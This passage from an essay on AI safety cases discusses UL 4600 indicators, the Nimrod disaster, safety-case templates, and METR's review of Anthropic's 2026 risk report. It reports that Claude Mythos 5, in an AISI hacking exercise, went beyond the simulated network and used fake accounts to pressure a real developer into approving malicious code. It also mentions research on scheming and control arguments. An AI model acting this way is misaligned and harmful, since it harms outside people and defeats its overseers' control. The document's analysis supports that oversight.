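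As in the heavy-tail calculation, each discovery is evidence about the size of the unknown hazardous area, which engineers can't inspect directly. If a company keeps finding new kinds of failure and dismisses each one as an edge case, it will underestimate how many are left.

UL 4600 adds safety performance indicators, which show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. Koopman and Kane define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to one of these claims. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument. A measurement of how smoothly a car takes corners is therefore a safety performance indicator only if some safety claim depends on it.

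This also gives a company an honest way to say that one failure doesn't change its conclusion. Suppose its safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet has driven that far. Koopman and Kane point out that a single incident may be the one the safety case allows. If the fleet's true incident rate equals the allowed rate, it has a 63% chance of at least one incident over that distance, but only an 8% chance of three or more and a 0.4% chance of five or more. The company can decide in advance how many incidents would lead it to withdraw the claim.

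Indicators have weaknesses too. A company can choose a lenient threshold, and it can't measure a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. An indicator based on reported incidents will also miss those that people dismiss and don't report.

### Do safety cases make people overconfident?

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

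Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who had investigated the Therac-25, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence against it. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The edge-case label gives someone with this bias a respectable reason to set aside an unwelcome result.

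The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer and renaming them "risk cases", so that people would think about danger when writing them. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Feakins and colleagues use the phrase "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision, and argue that safety cases should instead be based on hazard analysis throughout the system's life. Defeaters are another reply to Leveson, because they make searching for counterevidence part of writing a safety case.

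The Nimrod's history shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not whether the same people would have done better without one. Recording doubts as defeaters doesn't remove the bias if the team that built the system also decides which doubts have been answered. It would help if someone outside the team made that decision and received the list of excluded failures first.

### Safety cases for the most advanced AI

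Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, offered an early set of templates for advanced AI. They describe four kinds of argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe:

- inability, meaning that it couldn't cause one even if it tried;
- control, meaning that safeguards would stop it;
- trustworthiness, meaning that it wouldn't try;
- deference, meaning that AI advisers which have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

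An odd failure affects inability, control and trustworthiness arguments differently. Suppose a model writes working malware, but only in a very contrived test. That is a serious problem for an inability argument, which claims the model can't write malware at all. It matters to a control argument only if the safeguards were switched on. Its effect on a trustworthiness argument depends on whether the test resembles anything the model will encounter in use, so this is where a developer can most reasonably ask how unusual the situation was.

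Feakins and colleagues criticise the work that grew out of these templates for concentrating on the moment of release, when developers test a finished model, find nothing alarming and argue that they can deploy it. They point out that in aerospace, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They want developers to keep a hazard log from the start and document what they did about each residual risk. They use the example of research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The researchers reported cutting scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer may then accept the rest as residual risk.

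But to accept it sensibly, the developer would need to know what the remaining 1% consists of and how often users create similar situations. Feakins and colleagues don't supply such numbers. Their worked example, which covers deceptive models and dangerous weapons, has "X%" where the results should go, so it shows what a complete argument would look like without establishing whether anyone could complete one.

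Habli also worked on the BIG argument (2025), a broader framework from the University of York. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means considering safety together with other ethical issues, such as equity. This part of the argument would be a natural place to record a rare failure that always affects the same few people, like the wheelchair users who move backwards. "Integrated" means connecting the social, ethical and technical reasoning, and "grounded" means building on established safety practice, including attention to the context of use.

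The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is for collecting evidence about risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should produce and publish evidence rather than audit the claims. Cotra is probably right about the current claims, but a claim with a published threshold would be easier to check. Without a threshold, a company can call any new failure an edge case, and nobody can show that the failure contradicts what the company said.

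### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is one of the fullest public examples of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. The second of these concerns behaviour that appears only in certain situations, so it covers much of what people would call edge cases. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such behaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

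Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were enough to support that conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

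In terms of the 2024 templates, METR accepted an argument from inability and put much less weight on control and trustworthiness. Two readers can therefore agree that the risk is low and still disagree about what a new failure means. If a model attacks a real system, that is a serious problem for someone who relies on alignment training, while someone who relies on limited capabilities will care more about how competent the attack was. METR's reason will also stop holding sooner, since each more capable model weakens it.

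The review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, perhaps for good security reasons. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public report would have been too confident in it.

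METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high, but the warning is useful only if the company acknowledges it.

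Anthropic has also explained failures in a way that made them look isolated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. The letter said that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

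The misconfiguration explains how the model reached the internet. The model also had some reason to think its targets were fake, since Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration is only a triggering condition, and it doesn't explain what the model did next. The incident in UK AISI's hacking exercise, where the internet access was deliberate, also counts against treating the misconfiguration as the whole cause.

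### A record for one failure

A safety case could record the AISI incident as follows. The facts come from Anthropic's and AISI's accounts, while the remaining tests and the conditions for reopening are suggestions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Trigger: open internet access. Suspected weakness: the model decides without good reason that its targets are simulated. |
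| Exposure | 9 of 43 runs. The rate in customers' use is unknown. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. |
| Severity | The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. The cyber safeguards on general releases were off. |
| Tests done | AISI recreated the incident in simulations, saw the same faulty reasoning and found similar results in other companies' models. Still to do: repeat the exercise with the safeguards on, and vary how strongly the evidence suggests that the targets are real. |
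| Claim affected | "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", and any claim that the model stays within the task it is given. |
| Revised confidence | After this and similar incidents, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". |
| Reopen if | The behaviour occurs with safeguards on or in a customer's use; monitors miss more than one in ten planted examples; or Anthropic releases a more capable model. |

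Someone could add "edge case" to the description without changing any other entry. Separating the trigger from the suspected weakness in the description matters more than the label, because ending internet access removes only the trigger. The tests that distinguish a rare input from a gap in competence belong in the row for tests, including those whose results favoured the company.

The exposure entry should also state what was searched, because a count of incidents can look complete even if the search missed some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and Anthropic noticed them only while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

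Old ratings may also need revision. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists about the report, notes that Anthropic retroactively gave one category of chemical and biological risk a worse rating after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

The company should also decide in advance what would justify closing the record. If a new model repeats AISI's exercise in a realistic simulation and all 43 runs are clean, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 7% of such runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean runs, and even those would be weak evidence about real use if the model had recognised the simulation.
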